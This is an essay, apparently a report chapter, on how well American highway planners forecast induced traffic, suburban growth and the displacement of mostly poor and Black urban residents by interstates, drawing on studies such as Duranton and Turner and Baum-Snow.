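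Forecasts for later toll roads varied in accuracy. Traffic on the New Jersey Turnpike in 1953, its second full year, reached the level that consultants had predicted for 1975. The parallel free roads were soon carrying more traffic than when the turnpike opened, though the U.S. Bureau of Public Roads thought they would have been busier still without the turnpike. Diversion alone therefore cannot explain the turnpike's traffic, but general growth was also strong, with national traffic nearly doubling between 1940 and 1954. In Maine, raising the toll for a 47-mile trip from 50 cents to 75 had no visible effect on traffic growth, which again suggests that engineers had overestimated drivers' reluctance to pay. In Oklahoma, net revenue in 1954 on a toll road with ordinary terrain and traffic was within 3.5 percent of the estimate.

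MacDonald defended the bureau's position in an April 1947 letter to a New Hampshire newspaper editor, which the U.S. Department of Transportation reprints. He wrote that a toll of one cent a mile was equivalent to a petrol tax of 12 to 16 cents a gallon and was bound to deter some drivers. Many others could not use a toll road because their trips were too short. Surveys in eleven states had found that 79 to 88 percent of trips out of cities were shorter than 20 miles, but entrances on some proposed toll roads were 25 miles apart on average because toll gates were expensive to staff. The Pennsylvania Turnpike had room for 12,000 vehicles a day and carried barely enough to justify four lanes. Federal grants had covered $29.25 million of its original $71.5 million cost.

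The letter is a good argument for free roads, but it does not explain such a large error in a forecast that was supposed to allow for tolls. Its point about subsidy also weakened in 1955, when the bureau itself reported that the turnpike's revenues looked sufficient to have covered the whole cost, including the grants. The argument about short trips was awkward for the bureau's own plans. If tolls and distant gates were keeping most drivers away, a free expressway with frequent interchanges would attract far more of them, especially near cities, where MacDonald wanted to build.

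The 1934 speech and the 1939 report show that the bureau's engineers understood that superhighways might create their own demand, though they had no way to estimate how much. The writer Phil Patton was therefore wrong to claim later that the bureau "had no notion" of this.

### Downs's law and the attempt to measure it

By 1962 the interstates were reaching the cities, and Downs (1962), in *The Law of Peak-Hour Expressway Congestion*, turned the old observation into a general rule. On urban commuter expressways, peak traffic congestion "rises to meet maximum capacity", as Reason's review of one of Downs's later books put it (*Auto Mobility*, 1993). Under this law, a wider road can still carry more people and shorten the rush, so the law doesn't imply that new roads are useless.

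The law also gives no figure for a whole city. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, tried to supply one, using federal data on 228 American metropolitan areas for 1983, 1993 and 2003. In simplified form, their equation was

ln(Q) = a + ρ ln(R) + bX + error

where Q is the distance that all vehicles travel on a city's interstates, R is the length of those interstates multiplied by their number of lanes, and X stands for other features of the city, such as population and climate. Because both Q and R are in logarithms, ρ is the elasticity of driving with respect to lane-miles.

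States build roads where they expect traffic, so a city could have many lanes because its people drive a lot. In that case, ρ would be high even if new lanes had no effect. Duranton and Turner used three methods to address this. One compared different cities in the same year, adjusting for population and other features, and gave elasticities of 0.71 to 0.94 for interstates. Another compared each city with itself ten years earlier, which removes the effect of any permanent feature of the city, and gave values very close to 1.

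For the third approach, they looked for things that had influenced how many interstates a city received but did not otherwise affect how much its people drive now. They chose the government's 1947 highway plan, the railways of 1898 and the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850. Many interstates follow old railways or trails, and a company laying track in the 1890s could hardly have foreseen the commuting of the 1990s. The approach still assumes that, once population and geography are accounted for, the old routes affect driving only through the roads, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

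Duranton and Turner concluded that driving on interstates rises in proportion to their lane-miles. The extra driving came from existing residents, from trucks and other commercial traffic, and from people moving to the city. Surprisingly little was diverted from other roads. On other major urban roads, driving rose somewhat less, by 0.66 to 0.90 percent for each 1 percent increase in lane-miles, after the same kinds of adjustment. The historical routes did not help check these estimates.

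Suppose a city's expressways have 1,000 lane-miles and carry 10 million vehicle-miles a day, or 10,000 per lane-mile. The city then adds 100 lane-miles.

| Elasticity | Driving per day after the expansion | Vehicle-miles per lane-mile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no response) | 10.0 million | 9,090 |
| 0.3 | 10.3 million | 9,350 |
| 0.7 | 10.7 million | 9,720 |
| 1 | 11.0 million | 10,000 |

With an elasticity of 1, 10 percent more road brings 10 percent more driving, so each lane is as full as before and traffic moves no faster in the long run. The two middle rows span 0.3 to 0.7, the range Duranton and Turner give for most earlier studies. In those cases some relief remains, and it may be more useful than it appears, because a small drop in traffic can raise speeds considerably on a road close to capacity.

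Duranton and Turner's averages also show that most of the growth in driving had causes other than new roads. Between 1983 and 2003, the typical metropolitan area's interstate lane-miles rose by 12 percent, while driving on them slightly more than doubled. Even with an elasticity of 1, the new lanes would account for only about 12 percentage points of that growth. Rising incomes, population growth and the spread of car ownership presumably caused most of the rest. A forecaster who predicted those trends correctly but ignored induced traffic would have been roughly right about total driving but wrong about whether a new road would relieve congestion.

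### What the extra traffic is worth

Defenders of road-building reply that people make the extra trips because they want to. They argue that a worker who can reach a better job is better off even if the road is slow, and that a full road is no more a failure than a full school. Resources for the Future's *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion and Its Implications for Transportation Policy* accepts much of this argument. It holds that new traffic largely cancels the congestion relief from new roads, but that the roads are sometimes still worth building, particularly if drivers pay to use them.

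The reply is weakest when the elasticity is 1. If speeds return to where they started, someone who stayed at home before the widening faces the same slow trip afterwards and gains little by making it. Any large benefit must then come from something else, such as a shorter rush hour or cheaper land for housing. The lower the elasticity, the more time existing drivers save and the stronger the usual case for the road. An elasticity measured city by city can also overstate the national effect, because a family that moves from Ohio to Texas adds to driving in Texas but reduces it in Ohio.

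The dispute has had practical consequences. An earlier study by Mark Hansen found that new trips absorbed around nine-tenths of added road capacity, and opponents of highways immediately began citing it. Environmentalists in the San Francisco Bay Area delayed the region's five-year transport programme by suing over its omission of induced demand. Access Magazine's *Induced Travel Studies Inducing Bad Investments* objected that such disputes were holding up projects across the country. A later critique, the Reason Foundation's *Examining Claims About Induced Demand, Adding Road Capacity and Traffic Congestion*, argues that Duranton and Turner proved far less than opponents of new lanes claim. The critique is clearly right in one respect, because an estimate averaged over 228 areas cannot establish what will happen on a particular road.

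There is little evidence on whether agencies now allow for the effect. In the early 2010s several European governments still had transport policies that ignored it. SSTI's *induced traffic*, a page from an American transport policy group, describes the idea as now widely recognized but often treated as a technical matter for modellers rather than a basic fact about how people respond to roads. In the 2020 study, traffic on capacity projects slightly exceeded forecasts, which may mean that models still leave out some induced traffic, but counts taken soon after a road opens would miss the driving from houses not yet built.

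## Forecasts of suburbs and the decline of city centres

How far out builders can put the houses that follow a new road depends largely on the speed of travel. For someone willing to travel for t hours each way at v miles an hour, the land within reach of work is

area = π(vt)²

Tripling the speed of travel multiplies the area people can reach in a given time by nine. At 15 miles an hour, a plausible speed on crowded city streets, a half-hour trip covers 7.5 miles, and a circle of that radius contains about 177 square miles. At 45 miles an hour, the radius is 22.5 miles and the area is about 1,590 square miles. A million people spread evenly over the smaller circle would live at a density of about 5,700 per square mile, compared with about 630 in the larger one.

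A ninefold increase in area is an upper limit, because nobody can drive at 45 miles an hour in every direction. Suppose a city has a square grid of streets on which traffic moves at 15 miles an hour, and engineers build one expressway straight through the centre that drivers can enter at any street. Drivers cannot cut across the grid diagonally, so without the expressway about 113 square miles lie within half an hour of the centre. The expressway raises that to about 338 square miles, and a second one crossing it at the centre raises it to about 506, or four and a half times the original area. Most of the added land lies close to the new roads, so such a city should grow in strips.

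The calculation gives only the land people could settle. It also assumes they all keep working in the centre, and forecasters who relied on it tended to forget that this was an assumption.

### Wells on the spread of cities

In 1901, when Britain had hardly any cars, the English novelist H. G. Wells argued that the distribution of a country's population always depends directly on its means of transport. He made the argument in "The Probable Diffusion of Great Cities", a chapter of *Anticipations*. He assumed that most people would accept a daily journey of at most an hour each way. A town could therefore extend about four miles from its centre if people walked, and seven or eight if they used horses.

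Wells thought that railways had at first made cities more crowded. Long-distance lines brought trade and people into large cities but did not help people live farther from the centre, so the newcomers crowded within about four miles of it. Suburban trains then let some families live 10 or 12 miles out. Their houses clustered around stations, so the city took the shape of a star.

Wells expected the next stage to depend mainly on motor vehicles. In the book's opening chapter, he predicted that bus companies competing with suburban trains would tire of slow horse traffic and build private roads. These would be wide, with opposing streams of traffic kept apart and bridges where routes crossed. He thought the surface might well be good asphalt, but was more likely to be some quite new material. Apart from the surface, this fairly describes a motorway, although governments rather than bus companies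 built most motorways. He also expected faster trains, the telephone and a cheap parcel post to help scatter the population. He never said how much of the scattering would be due to motor roads, and his arithmetic works just as well for a fast train.

He calculated that ordinary workers travelling at 30 miles an hour could live anywhere in a circle of more than 2,800 square miles. He assumed that better-off people would travel at more than 100 miles an hour. He predicted that by 2000 a Londoner might be able to live almost anywhere in England and Wales south of Nottingham and east of Exeter, and that the country from Washington to Albany would be "available" to citizens of New York and Philadelphia.

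Wells correctly predicted the effect and its direction a century ahead, but he was much less accurate about its size. Few people can travel 100 miles from home to work in an hour, and he did not foresee the planning laws that kept much of the land around London free of new houses. He also expected London's population to pass 20 million and thought New York, Philadelphia and Chicago would probably reach 40 million each. Greater London had about 7 million people in 2001.

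Wells's method deserves more credit than his numbers. He admitted that he had earlier extrapolated London's sevenfold population growth over a hundred years and imagined gigantic tenements over roofed streets. He gave up that picture when he asked what had made the city grow and whether the cause would last.

He was more conservative about the centre. He expected homes to leave and some businesses to follow, such as publishers, who no longer needed to be near anyone in particular. But he thought shops, theatres and offices would stay and keep land prices high, and the centre would become "essentially a bazaar", with covered walks and moving platforms. This was a decent forecast for London's West End but a poor one for the typical American downtown.

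### Roads without towns

By 1930 Americans could see buildings spreading along main roads, and the forester and regional planner Benton MacKaye proposed a way to prevent this. His "townless highway" would pass between towns instead of through them and have no houses, shops or private driveways along it. Moore's *The New Explorations of a Geotechnician* describes his 1930 proposal for such a bypass around Boston. In 1931 MacKaye and the critic Lewis Mumford argued for townless highways more generally in *Harper's* magazine.

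The proposal predicted that a road without frontage would leave the countryside open. Massachusetts later rebuilt Route 128, the existing road around Boston, as an expressway, and opened the first stretch in 1951. Electronics firms and industrial parks soon gathered near its interchanges. Controlling access kept buildings off the edge of the road but made the land around each entrance more valuable.

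### Three claims from 1944

Highway officials shared MacKaye's hope. The National Interregional Highway Committee mapped the built-up area of several cities at successive dates, and the later maps showed growth in "slender fingers" along the main roads, with wedges of open land between them. The committee concluded that roads built to a higher standard would have the same effect "in exaggerated degree".

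This first claim correctly predicted that the change would happen and in which direction. *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?* (Baum-Snow 2007) covers 139 American metropolitan areas. Their combined population grew from 93 million in 1950 to 160 million in 1990, while the population living inside the 1950 boundaries of their central cities fell from 44.7 million to 37.1 million. The committee's forecast can't be scored on size or timing because it specified neither.

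It was also partly right about the shape of the growth. In Austin, Texas, nearly all new housing between 1950 and 1990 went up along the north–south interstate. Across all 139 areas, however, the ribbons had mostly broadened into whole suburbs. Population density in 1990 fell by only about 2 percent with each mile from the nearest interstate, compared with about 11 percent with each mile from the central business district.

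The committee's second claim was that limiting access would restrain this growth. If drivers could not get on or off for a substantial distance beyond some chosen point, that "would probably discourage" settlement from spreading much farther out. States did build the interstates without driveways or crossings, but they put interchanges throughout the suburbs, and houses, offices and shopping centres grew up around them. In practice, limited-access roads encouraged the growth that the committee expected them to restrain. Its claim about long stretches without entrances went largely untested near big cities, where such roads would have been of little use to the people paying for them.

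The committee also suggested ring roads and branch roads to fill in the wedges, so that whole areas would develop evenly. These roads could change the shape of the suburbs but were unlikely to make them smaller.

Its third claim was that the central business district was "likely to remain the objective and the source" of much daily traffic for the foreseeable future. It based this on surveys that asked drivers where they were going. On the main roads into three cities of at least 300,000 people, more than 90 percent of vehicles were bound for the city itself. At most 2,269 of the 20,500 vehicles that reached Washington on the road from Baltimore could have used a bypass. The largest group of city-bound drivers was going to or from the business centre, so the committee wanted the new roads to run close to it.

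A lenient judge could call this claim correct. The number of jobs in central cities rose from 20 million in 1950 to 27 million in 1990, according to Baum-Snow, and downtown generally remained a city's largest cluster of offices. But jobs in metropolitan areas rose from 40 million to 87 million, so the central cities' share fell from 50 percent to 31 percent. These figures cover entire central cities, many of which annexed land during that period, so the share of jobs near the business centre must have been lower still. The committee's surveys of drivers in the 1930s were sound, but they could not record trips to office parks that did not yet exist.

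A less noticed forecast in the same chapter was that cities would grow little from then on, and that planners should not expect increases like those of the past. The central cities did grow by only 14 percent in forty years within their legal boundaries, but metropolitan areas grew by 72 percent, and their suburbs needed most of the new roads.

### Mumford's fifteen years

Mumford thought that Congress had funded the interstates without understanding them. In his article *The Highway and the City*, Mumford (1958) predicted that Americans would find out what they had done "within the next fifteen years", and that by then it would be too late to repair all the damage to cities, the countryside and the efficient organization of industry and transport.

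Unlike the committee, Mumford set a deadline, 1973, and his timing was good. The population inside the 1950 city boundaries fell by 1.6 million in the 1960s and by 4.7 million in the 1970s, so the deadline fell during the steepest decline. It is harder to say how much of that decline counts as damage, or how much of it the highways caused.

The evidence gives less support to Mumford's forecast about industry. *Highways and Urban Decentralization*, an undated report from the Urban Transportation Center at the University of Illinois at Chicago, reviewed the research on roads and business. It quotes a 1992 overview that found an emerging consensus that public works, including highways, have a weak positive effect on private economic activity. Highway promoters had promised a larger benefit, but Mumford had predicted harm.

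### How much the expressways contributed

Suburbs and expressways expanded at the same time, so their history alone cannot show which caused the other. State governments built some urban roads because commuters were already moving out. Baum-Snow tried to separate the effect of expressways on suburbs from the effect of suburbs on expressways.

He counted the "rays" of each metropolitan area, meaning expressways that connect the central business district to the suburbs. A road that passes straight through counts as two rays and one that ends downtown as one. The average central city had almost none in 1950 and 2.7 in 1990. In simplified form, his main equation was

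Δln(C) = a + bΔH + controls + error

where C is the population inside the central city's 1950 boundaries, H is the number of rays, and Δ means the change between 1950 and 1990. The controls included the size of the city, the growth of the whole metropolitan area and changes in income. He had to hold the boundaries fixed because so many cities annexed their suburbs. Austin, for instance, expanded from 32 square miles to 218, and its population would otherwise seem to have boomed while the old city emptied.

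To isolate the effect of the roads, Baum-Snow used the 1947 national highway plan, as Duranton and Turner later did for traffic. He first used the plan to estimate how many rays each city would have received. After controlling for other factors, he found that each planned ray was associated with about half a ray actually built. He then compared population changes with these predicted rays, which exclude roads that states added later in response to commuters.

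The approach works only if the planners of 1947 did not give more routes to cities that were about to lose people to their suburbs. Baum-Snow argued that the planners wanted to link distant cities for trade and defence, and that the 1944 Act never mentions local commuting. This argument is slightly overstated, because the committee whose report shaped the plan also wanted its city routes to carry local traffic. Still, the number of routes a city got depended mainly on its size and on which other cities lay around it. The approach is also supported by the findings that planned rays were unrelated to a metropolitan area's growth in the 1940s and did not predict changes in central-city population between 1910 and 1950.

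Baum-Snow concluded that each ray, a highway running out from the city centre, reduced central-city population by about 9 percent. A highway passing through counts as two rays, so it reduced the population by about 18 percent. He calculated that without the interstates, the combined population of the central cities would have grown by about 8 percent instead of falling by 17 percent.

The direction of this effect is well established, but its size is less certain. Over the full forty years, Baum-Snow estimated about 6 percent per ray without the 1947 plan and about 12 percent with it. Using the plan should have lowered the estimate if states had mainly been building roads where people were leaving anyway. Baum-Snow attributed most of the gap to suburban expressways, which the count of rays omits. When he included them, the estimates fell to about 4 and 7 percent, which he regarded as a lower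 bound. The estimates also cover people who left for any reason connected with the roads, including noise and the demolition of homes, not just faster commuting.

The effect was only about half as large between 1950 and 1970 as over the full forty years, partly because many of the roads were new and partly because people take a long time to move. In 1970, anyone judging the forecasts of suburban growth would have seen only part of the interstates' eventual effect.

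The central cities' share of the metropolitan population would have fallen even without the interstates. It was 48 percent in 1950, and by 1990 the same land held only 23 percent. Baum-Snow estimated that it would have held about 30 percent if the interstates had not been built. He attributed about one-third of the central cities' decline relative to their metropolitan areas to the highways.

### Chicago and the case for incomes

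The Urban Transportation Center was more sceptical about the highways' role. To measure how spread out the people of Chicago's six-county region were, its researchers estimated the average squared distance between pairs of residents, using the centre and population of each township. The square root of that average, a rough guide to the typical distance between two residents, rose from 18 miles in 1930 to 26 in 1990.

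| Decade | Increase in the measure (square miles) | Percentage increase | Main expressways completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930s | 13.9 | 4 | – |
| 1940s | 44.7 | 13 | – |
| 1950s | 97.6 | 25 | Edens, Northwest Tollway, Tri-State Tollway |
| 1960s | 69.8 | 14 | Kennedy, Eisenhower, Dan Ryan, Stevenson |
| 1970s | 60.5 | 11 | I-290 extension, East-West Tollway |
| 1980s | 45.1 | 7 | North-South Tollway |

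The researchers found no link between the pace of decentralization in the Chicago region and the completion of its expressways. The region spread fastest in the 1950s, before any of the four main expressways between downtown and the suburbs was finished, and more slowly in every later decade. Population along the future routes of the Tri-State and East-West tollways had already grown strongly in the 1940s. Even in the 1920s, a core of about forty square miles lost people while dozens of suburbs grew by more than half.

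They thought the main cause was rising income, because people who earn more want more space. Crowded cities in poor countries fit this explanation. In 1991 Lagos had about 143,000 people per square mile in its built-up area, while Tokyo had 25,000 and Chicago 8,600. Smaller households also added to the demand for land. The average Chicago household shrank from 4.8 people in 1900 to 2.7 in 1990, so the same population needed 77 percent more homes. Commercial building space per worker grew too, from 675 square feet nationally in 1983 to 953 in 1992.

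However, comparing cities across countries cannot separate the effect of income from that of the car, because richer people buy both more land and the cars that let them reach it. A family in Lagos with an American income but no car or fast train would probably still have lived near its work.

The Chicago timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Builders and home-buyers could act on a planned road before it opened, as the researchers warned, and several expressways opened in sections years before they were completed. The spread slowed after 1960, but it might have slowed even more without the roads. The study covered only one region, so it could not compare Chicago with a similar region that built fewer expressways. The state's toll road authority, which had an interest in the answer, also commissioned the study.

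Chicago shows that a city can spread rapidly without finished expressways, which is compatible with Baum-Snow's finding that cities with more expressways lost more of their central population. Rising incomes may also have contributed, since his results show that central cities declined faster in decades when incomes grew faster. He also cites other economists' work on racial prejudice, crime and the desegregation of city schools as causes of the move to the suburbs, which forecasters could not have predicted from travel times.

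Both studies estimate what expressways added in a country that already had tens of millions of cars. They don't test Wells's broader claim about transport, and they can't show what American cities would look like if the car had never spread.

### The loss of trade and jobs downtown

Wells and the committee measured distance from the centre and expected most business to stay there. But once staff and customers drive, an employer no longer needs to be where the railways and streetcars meet. According to the Urban Transportation Center, the average car trip to work in the Chicago region grew only from 7.1 to 7.3 miles between 1970 and 1990 and took slightly less time. One reason is that many jobs had moved out of the centre too.

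The new roads explain the movement of homes better than the movement of jobs. Baum-Snow (2011), in *Urban Transport Expansions, Employment Decentralization, and the Spatial Scope of Agglomeration Economies*, estimated that highways moved significantly more homes than jobs out of central cities between 1960 and 2000. Yet jobs had left at least as fast as residents between 1950 and 1990, so something else must have been drawing employers out. The 1944 committee had identified part of the reason, which was that modern factories needed more land than they could afford in the city. It correctly expected them to keep choosing sites farther out.

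By 1944, downtown shops were also losing trade and cities were losing taxable property. The committee noted both losses, and that downtown land was often worth less than it had been twenty years earlier. It did not project these losses forward or foresee how they could lead to further losses. According to the Urban Transportation Center, when better-off households move outside the city limits, the city has to raise tax rates or cut services such as schools, and either gives more households a reason to leave.

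The committee treated the losses as a result of poor planning that better planning could correct. But it recognized, in a passage reprinted in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Urban Design Principles*, that a badly placed road would be "an all too durable reminder of planning that was bad".

Forecasters predicted the spread of homes decades in advance, and so did even the officials who wanted the roads. They did not foresee how far jobs, shops and tax revenue would follow, although the committee had much of the evidence by 1944. It planned routes into the centre on the assumption that downtown would keep its traffic. According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Chicago-Area Expressways in 2003*, the city's expressways were meant to make the centre easier to reach from the suburbs, but they also drew businesses and residents outward.

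## Homes cleared for urban highways and the warnings that were not followed

An expressway from the suburbs to the central business district had to cross the areas in between. In 1944 the National Interregional Highway Committee wrote that the downtown of a typical American city was surrounded by a slum of mixed uses and run-down buildings, then a larger "blighted area" of ageing houses, and then the newer suburbs. Bel Geddes had wanted motorways to stay out of cities. By taking them close to downtown instead, the committee also chose to route many of them through poor people's homes.

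### Why the routes ran through poor districts

Land in a built-up area could cost far more than the road. In Detroit, the property needed to widen three miles of Woodward Avenue had cost more than $9.8 million, out of a total of about $11 million. The committee cited an estimate that the same money would have paid for 11 miles of limited-access highway on less expensive land. It thought most urban expressways would need a strip a block wide, so engineers had a strong reason to look for cheap land.

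The committee suggested routing highways through undeveloped land and along river banks, the edges of parks and the valleys of small streams. Some of these valleys contained "neighborhoods of cheap, run-down houses and shacks". The committee thought they might offer "the most fortunate of opportunities" for a road into the city, because they often led toward the centre, few streets crossed them, and the road would remove an eyesore. It also said that demolishing buildings in blighted areas might be "an end desirable in itself".

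Slum clearance had been part of the case for urban expressways since at least 1939. Mohl (2002), in *The Interstates and the Cities*, quotes Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace, who told Roosevelt that older cities had a wide border of "decadent and dying property" around their cores. Wallace thought buying this land for highways and redevelopment would help clear the run-down property. Mayors and downtown businesses liked the idea, and the tenants who would have to leave had few advocates in Congress until the 1960s.

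A highway department's accounts did not include what the tenants lost. Suppose a department can choose a route through a poor district, where the property costs $4 million and 1,000 families rent their homes, or one beside a rail yard and a shopping street, where the property costs $7 million and 200 families would have to move. If the department owes tenants nothing, the route through the poor district is $3 million cheaper. If it had to spend $5,000 per family on replacement housing, that route would cost $9 million and the other $8 million.

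But cheap land does not explain the whole pattern. In *Displacement and Infrastructure Provision* (2022, revised March 2026), Valenzuela-Casasempere matched addresses in the 1950 census to the interstates that states later built. After he allowed for distance from the city centre, people living within two kilometres of a future interstate were 10 percentage points more likely to be Black than people about 7.5 kilometres away. Homes near the routes had been worth about 22 percent less in 1940.

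He then examined the routes in the "Yellow Book", federal engineers' 1955 maps of proposed urban interstates, which were drawn largely with cost in mind. Along those routes the racial gap was less than a third as large and could easily have been due to chance. State highway departments chose the final routes, and where they departed from the federal maps, the roads tended to run nearer to Black neighbourhoods. This does not prove that officials chose routes by race, but it fits what happened in several cities. In Miami, planners rejected a route along an abandoned railway and sent Interstate 95 through Overtown, the centre of the city's Black life. Nashville officials added a curve to Interstate 40 in 1967 to avoid a white community, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The racist history of America's interstate highway boom* (2021). In Houston, the Baker Institute found that every school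 demolished for highways was in a mostly Black neighbourhood.

The committee warned that a badly placed road would be a "reminder of planning that was bad," in the same chapter where it praised the stream valleys. These passages can be reconciled because the committee regarded slum clearance as good planning and was worried about roads that would distort the city's growth. It wanted highway and housing authorities to agree on routes and buy land together, which might have produced new homes near the old ones.

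The committee's chapter on city routes does not estimate how many people would have to move, although it reports how much tyre rubber a driver loses by stopping at a traffic light. The committee could have made a rough estimate. Its recommended system included 2,123 miles of route inside cities of 10,000 people or more, and a strip 200 feet wide covers about 0.038 square miles for each mile of road. If that land held 5,000 to 10,000 people per square mile, the roads would displace between 400,000 and 800,000 people.

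### How many people lost their homes

Nobody kept a full count of the people displaced by urban highways. Highway agencies did not have to pay tenants for moving, so they had little reason to record how many there were. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz, whom Valenzuela-Casasempere cites, added that accurate counts would have exposed officials to legal liability.

Recent accounts most often put the number of households displaced at 475,000 between 1957 and 1977. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) attributes this figure to the US Department of Transportation. Anthony Foxx, then the Transportation Secretary, rounded it to "almost half a million" on a speaking tour described in Streetsblog's *Anthony Foxx Wants to Repair the Damage Done By Urban Highways* (2016). The Los Angeles Times figure of more than 1 million people over two decades is probably the same estimate, since 475,000 households would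 be about 1.4 million people at three per household.

Schwartz had put the number at more than a million for the shorter period from 1956 to 1970. But Mohl also quotes the planning scholar Alan Altshuler, who recalled a general belief in the mid-1960s that the system would displace a million people by the time it was finished. Some later statements that it displaced a million may therefore repeat a forecast. The Congress for the New Urbanism, an American planning organization, also estimates that highways displaced at least a million people, citing a congressional study from 1965, when much of the system was still unbuilt.

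Valenzuela-Casasempere made his own count from individual addresses. He drew a strip at least 150 feet wide along each stretch of interstate that opened between 1956 and 1970, and found that 456,405 people lived within those strips in 1950. This is a lower bound, because he could locate only 58.5 percent of households in the 168 metropolitan areas he studied. If the other households were equally likely to be within the strips, the total would be about 780,000, not counting anyone outside those areas or displaced after 1970. The estimates are therefore closer together than they first appear.

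Valenzuela-Casasempere supports his count with a federal estimate that highways displaced 33,070 people a year between April 1965 and October 1966. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the other figures. According to Mohl, federal highway construction in the 1960s was destroying 37,000 urban homes a year, enough to house roughly 110,000 people. The federal estimate may have counted households rather than people, in which case it supports the higher totals.

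There is no reliable national figure for the share of displaced people who were Black. Foxx said that most were people with low incomes and people of colour. The Philadelphia Inquirer says only that most lived in poor urban areas with high concentrations of people of colour, which doesn't show who in those areas lost their homes. Some local figures are clearer. For example, Interstate 94 displaced one-seventh of the Black residents of St. Paul, Minnesota.

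Displacement continued on a smaller scale after the main building period. State reports since 1991 total more than 82,000 displaced households, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How we reported the story on highway displacements* (2021). This is an undercount because many states reported irregularly.

### What the law offered them

When a state took a house for an interstate in the late 1950s, it paid the owner the market value. Federal law gave tenants nothing, not even moving costs. The Housing Act of 1949 had required local agencies to find new homes for people displaced by slum clearance, so a family's rights depended on whether the government was demolishing its building for slum clearance or for a road.

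The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1962 made relocation help a condition of federal highway money, but only from July 1965, and it capped payments to families at $200. Only fifteen states had relocation programmes by the middle of 1965, and thirty-three had them by the start of 1967. The average payment that year was $110. The government counted nearly 50,000 people displaced between April 1965 and October 1966. Of these, 37 percent asked for advice and 15 percent found housing through it. By then the states had built most of the urban interstates. In 1971 the Uniform Relocation Assistance and Real Property Acquisition Act set common rules for all federal projects.

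### Who foresaw the harm

MacDonald, who chaired the 1944 committee, saw the housing problem more clearly than most engineers. In 1947 he said that "the homes of people who have nowhere to go should not be destroyed", and that cities should provide new housing before demolishing the old. His bureau surveyed the states that year and found that most had done little or nothing to prepare. Chicago expected several planned expressways to destroy more than 8,100 homes but had made no arrangements for the people living in them.

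But MacDonald was also enthusiastic about clearance. In another 1947 speech he called it "a happy circumstance" that families could re-establish themselves elsewhere while the decaying centre became a public asset. He expected them to move to new suburbs and commute on the new roads, but many did not. Segregation kept most Black families out of the suburbs, and Mohl describes them moving instead into white working-class districts on the edge of the neighbourhoods they had left. Valenzuela-Casasempere found that displaced people were slightly more likely than their former neighbours to stay in the same metropolitan area for the rest of their lives, and ended up in worse neighbourhoods.

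Bartholomew, the city planner on the committee, was more concerned with how a road would fit the city around it. *A Tale of Two Visions* (Brown 2002) contrasts him with Robert Moses, who built New York's expressways and advised other cities on theirs. Bartholomew wanted local officials to choose the routes, because he thought state engineers had no experience of building freeways in cities and would overlook their other effects. He also wanted designs to vary with the surroundings. In 1930 he had limited the capacity of his proposed superhighways near St. Louis so that they would not bring more cars onto the city's streets than the streets could carry. A 1939 plan by Los Angeles's own engineering board had a similar aim. Its freeways, with a design speed of 45 miles an hour, would have been narrower than those the state later built and easier to fit between existing buildings.

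Moses judged a road by the traffic it carried. In 1951 he wrote that he saw "no answer to the congestion problem" except more vigorous public support for his programme of hundreds of miles of expressways. In Hartford, Connecticut, his consultants moved a proposed freeway from a park to a slum, partly because urban renewal funds could then help pay for it.

Bartholomew and Moses differed less clearly on displacement. Bartholomew signed the 1944 report, including its passage on the benefits of demolition, and by 1954 his plan for Atlanta made "rapid and uninterrupted travel" the objective. Moses accepted the demolition of homes more readily than Bartholomew did, but in 1955 he urged a House committee to pay tenants for relocation, which Congress did not do. Mohl attributes Moses's advice partly to fairness and partly to a wish to head off opposition in the neighbourhoods.

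Other planners raised concerns after Congress had funded the roads. John Howard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that the roads might displace as much as 10 percent of the population in some central cities. At a conference in Hartford in 1957, Mumford proposed delaying the urban sections until cities had made plans for them.

### Why the advice dropped out

The committee had recommended that state and local officials choose urban routes together, but the states had the money because they collected petrol taxes, and cities had no comparable source of funds. Los Angeles officials liked their 1939 plan but could not raise the $1 billion or more it would have cost.

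The 1956 Act made this imbalance much larger. Taxes on fuel and tyres went into a trust fund that paid the 90 percent federal share, while state highway departments chose the routes and built the roads. Cities could turn the money down and pay for slower or narrower roads themselves, but few did.

The funding rules also made rehousing expensive for the states, which paid 10 percent of construction costs but the full cost of moving tenants. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have counted relocation payments as construction costs, with the same 90 percent federal share. A Senate committee removed the provision, Senator Herbert Lehman of New York tried unsuccessfully to restore it, and the final Act left it out.

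MacDonald's attempt to link highways with housing had already failed. President Harry Truman rejected the idea in 1949 because he expected it to be expensive and hard to get through Congress. The roads bureau moved to the Department of Commerce that year, and MacDonald left in 1953 when President Dwight Eisenhower did not reappoint him. The engineers who took over had narrower technical interests.

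Seely (2007) argues in *Engineers and Highway Development* that federal highway engineers had more influence over national road policy than almost anyone else from 1916 to 1960. Politicians trusted them as impartial experts, and their bureau supplied the figures that everyone used. The bureau focused so heavily on moving vehicles that it rarely considered land use in its planning. Engineers could count cars and map where drivers wanted to go, but planners had little data on what a road would do to a neighbourhood.

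The timetable probably made matters worse. The 1956 programme was supposed to take thirteen years, and most cities had no plan for the roads to fit into. *Urban Expressways* (Canna, 2024) describes a shortage of trained planners, with only 25 university planning programmes in the country by 1957.

Mayors lobbied hard for urban interstates, so the states did not simply impose the roads on unwilling cities (Deutsch, 2013, *The Origins of Metropolitan Transportation Planning in Travel Demand Forecasting, 1944-1962*). Ben West, the mayor of Nashville, told Congress on behalf of the country's cities that they could no longer cope with growing traffic. He also hoped that highway money would pay for city planning.

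In June 1962, engineers, planners, architects and officials met at Hershey, Pennsylvania, to discuss freeways in cities. Earlier conferences at Hartford in 1957 and Sagamore in 1958 had discussed many of the same issues. The Hershey participants concluded that nobody could sensibly design highways for a city that lacked an adequate plan, and they called on cities to speed up their planning. Eldridge Lovelace, a partner in Bartholomew's firm, blamed the trouble on too many single-purpose agencies, each pursuing its own goal.

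Four months later President John F. Kennedy signed the 1962 Act, whose planning rule applied to every metropolitan area of more than 50,000 people. Congress was already considering the bill when the Hershey conference met, so the conference probably reflected the change more than it caused it. The rule covered ten subjects, including land use and "social and community values", but it had little effect on the roads cities already expected. The Act did not say what to do with routes approved in 1955, so planners had to treat them as settled. Highway departments ran many of the new studies. Norton (1996), in *Fighting Traffic*, reports that no city lost federal money for failing to comply.

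### Did officials know and go ahead anyway?

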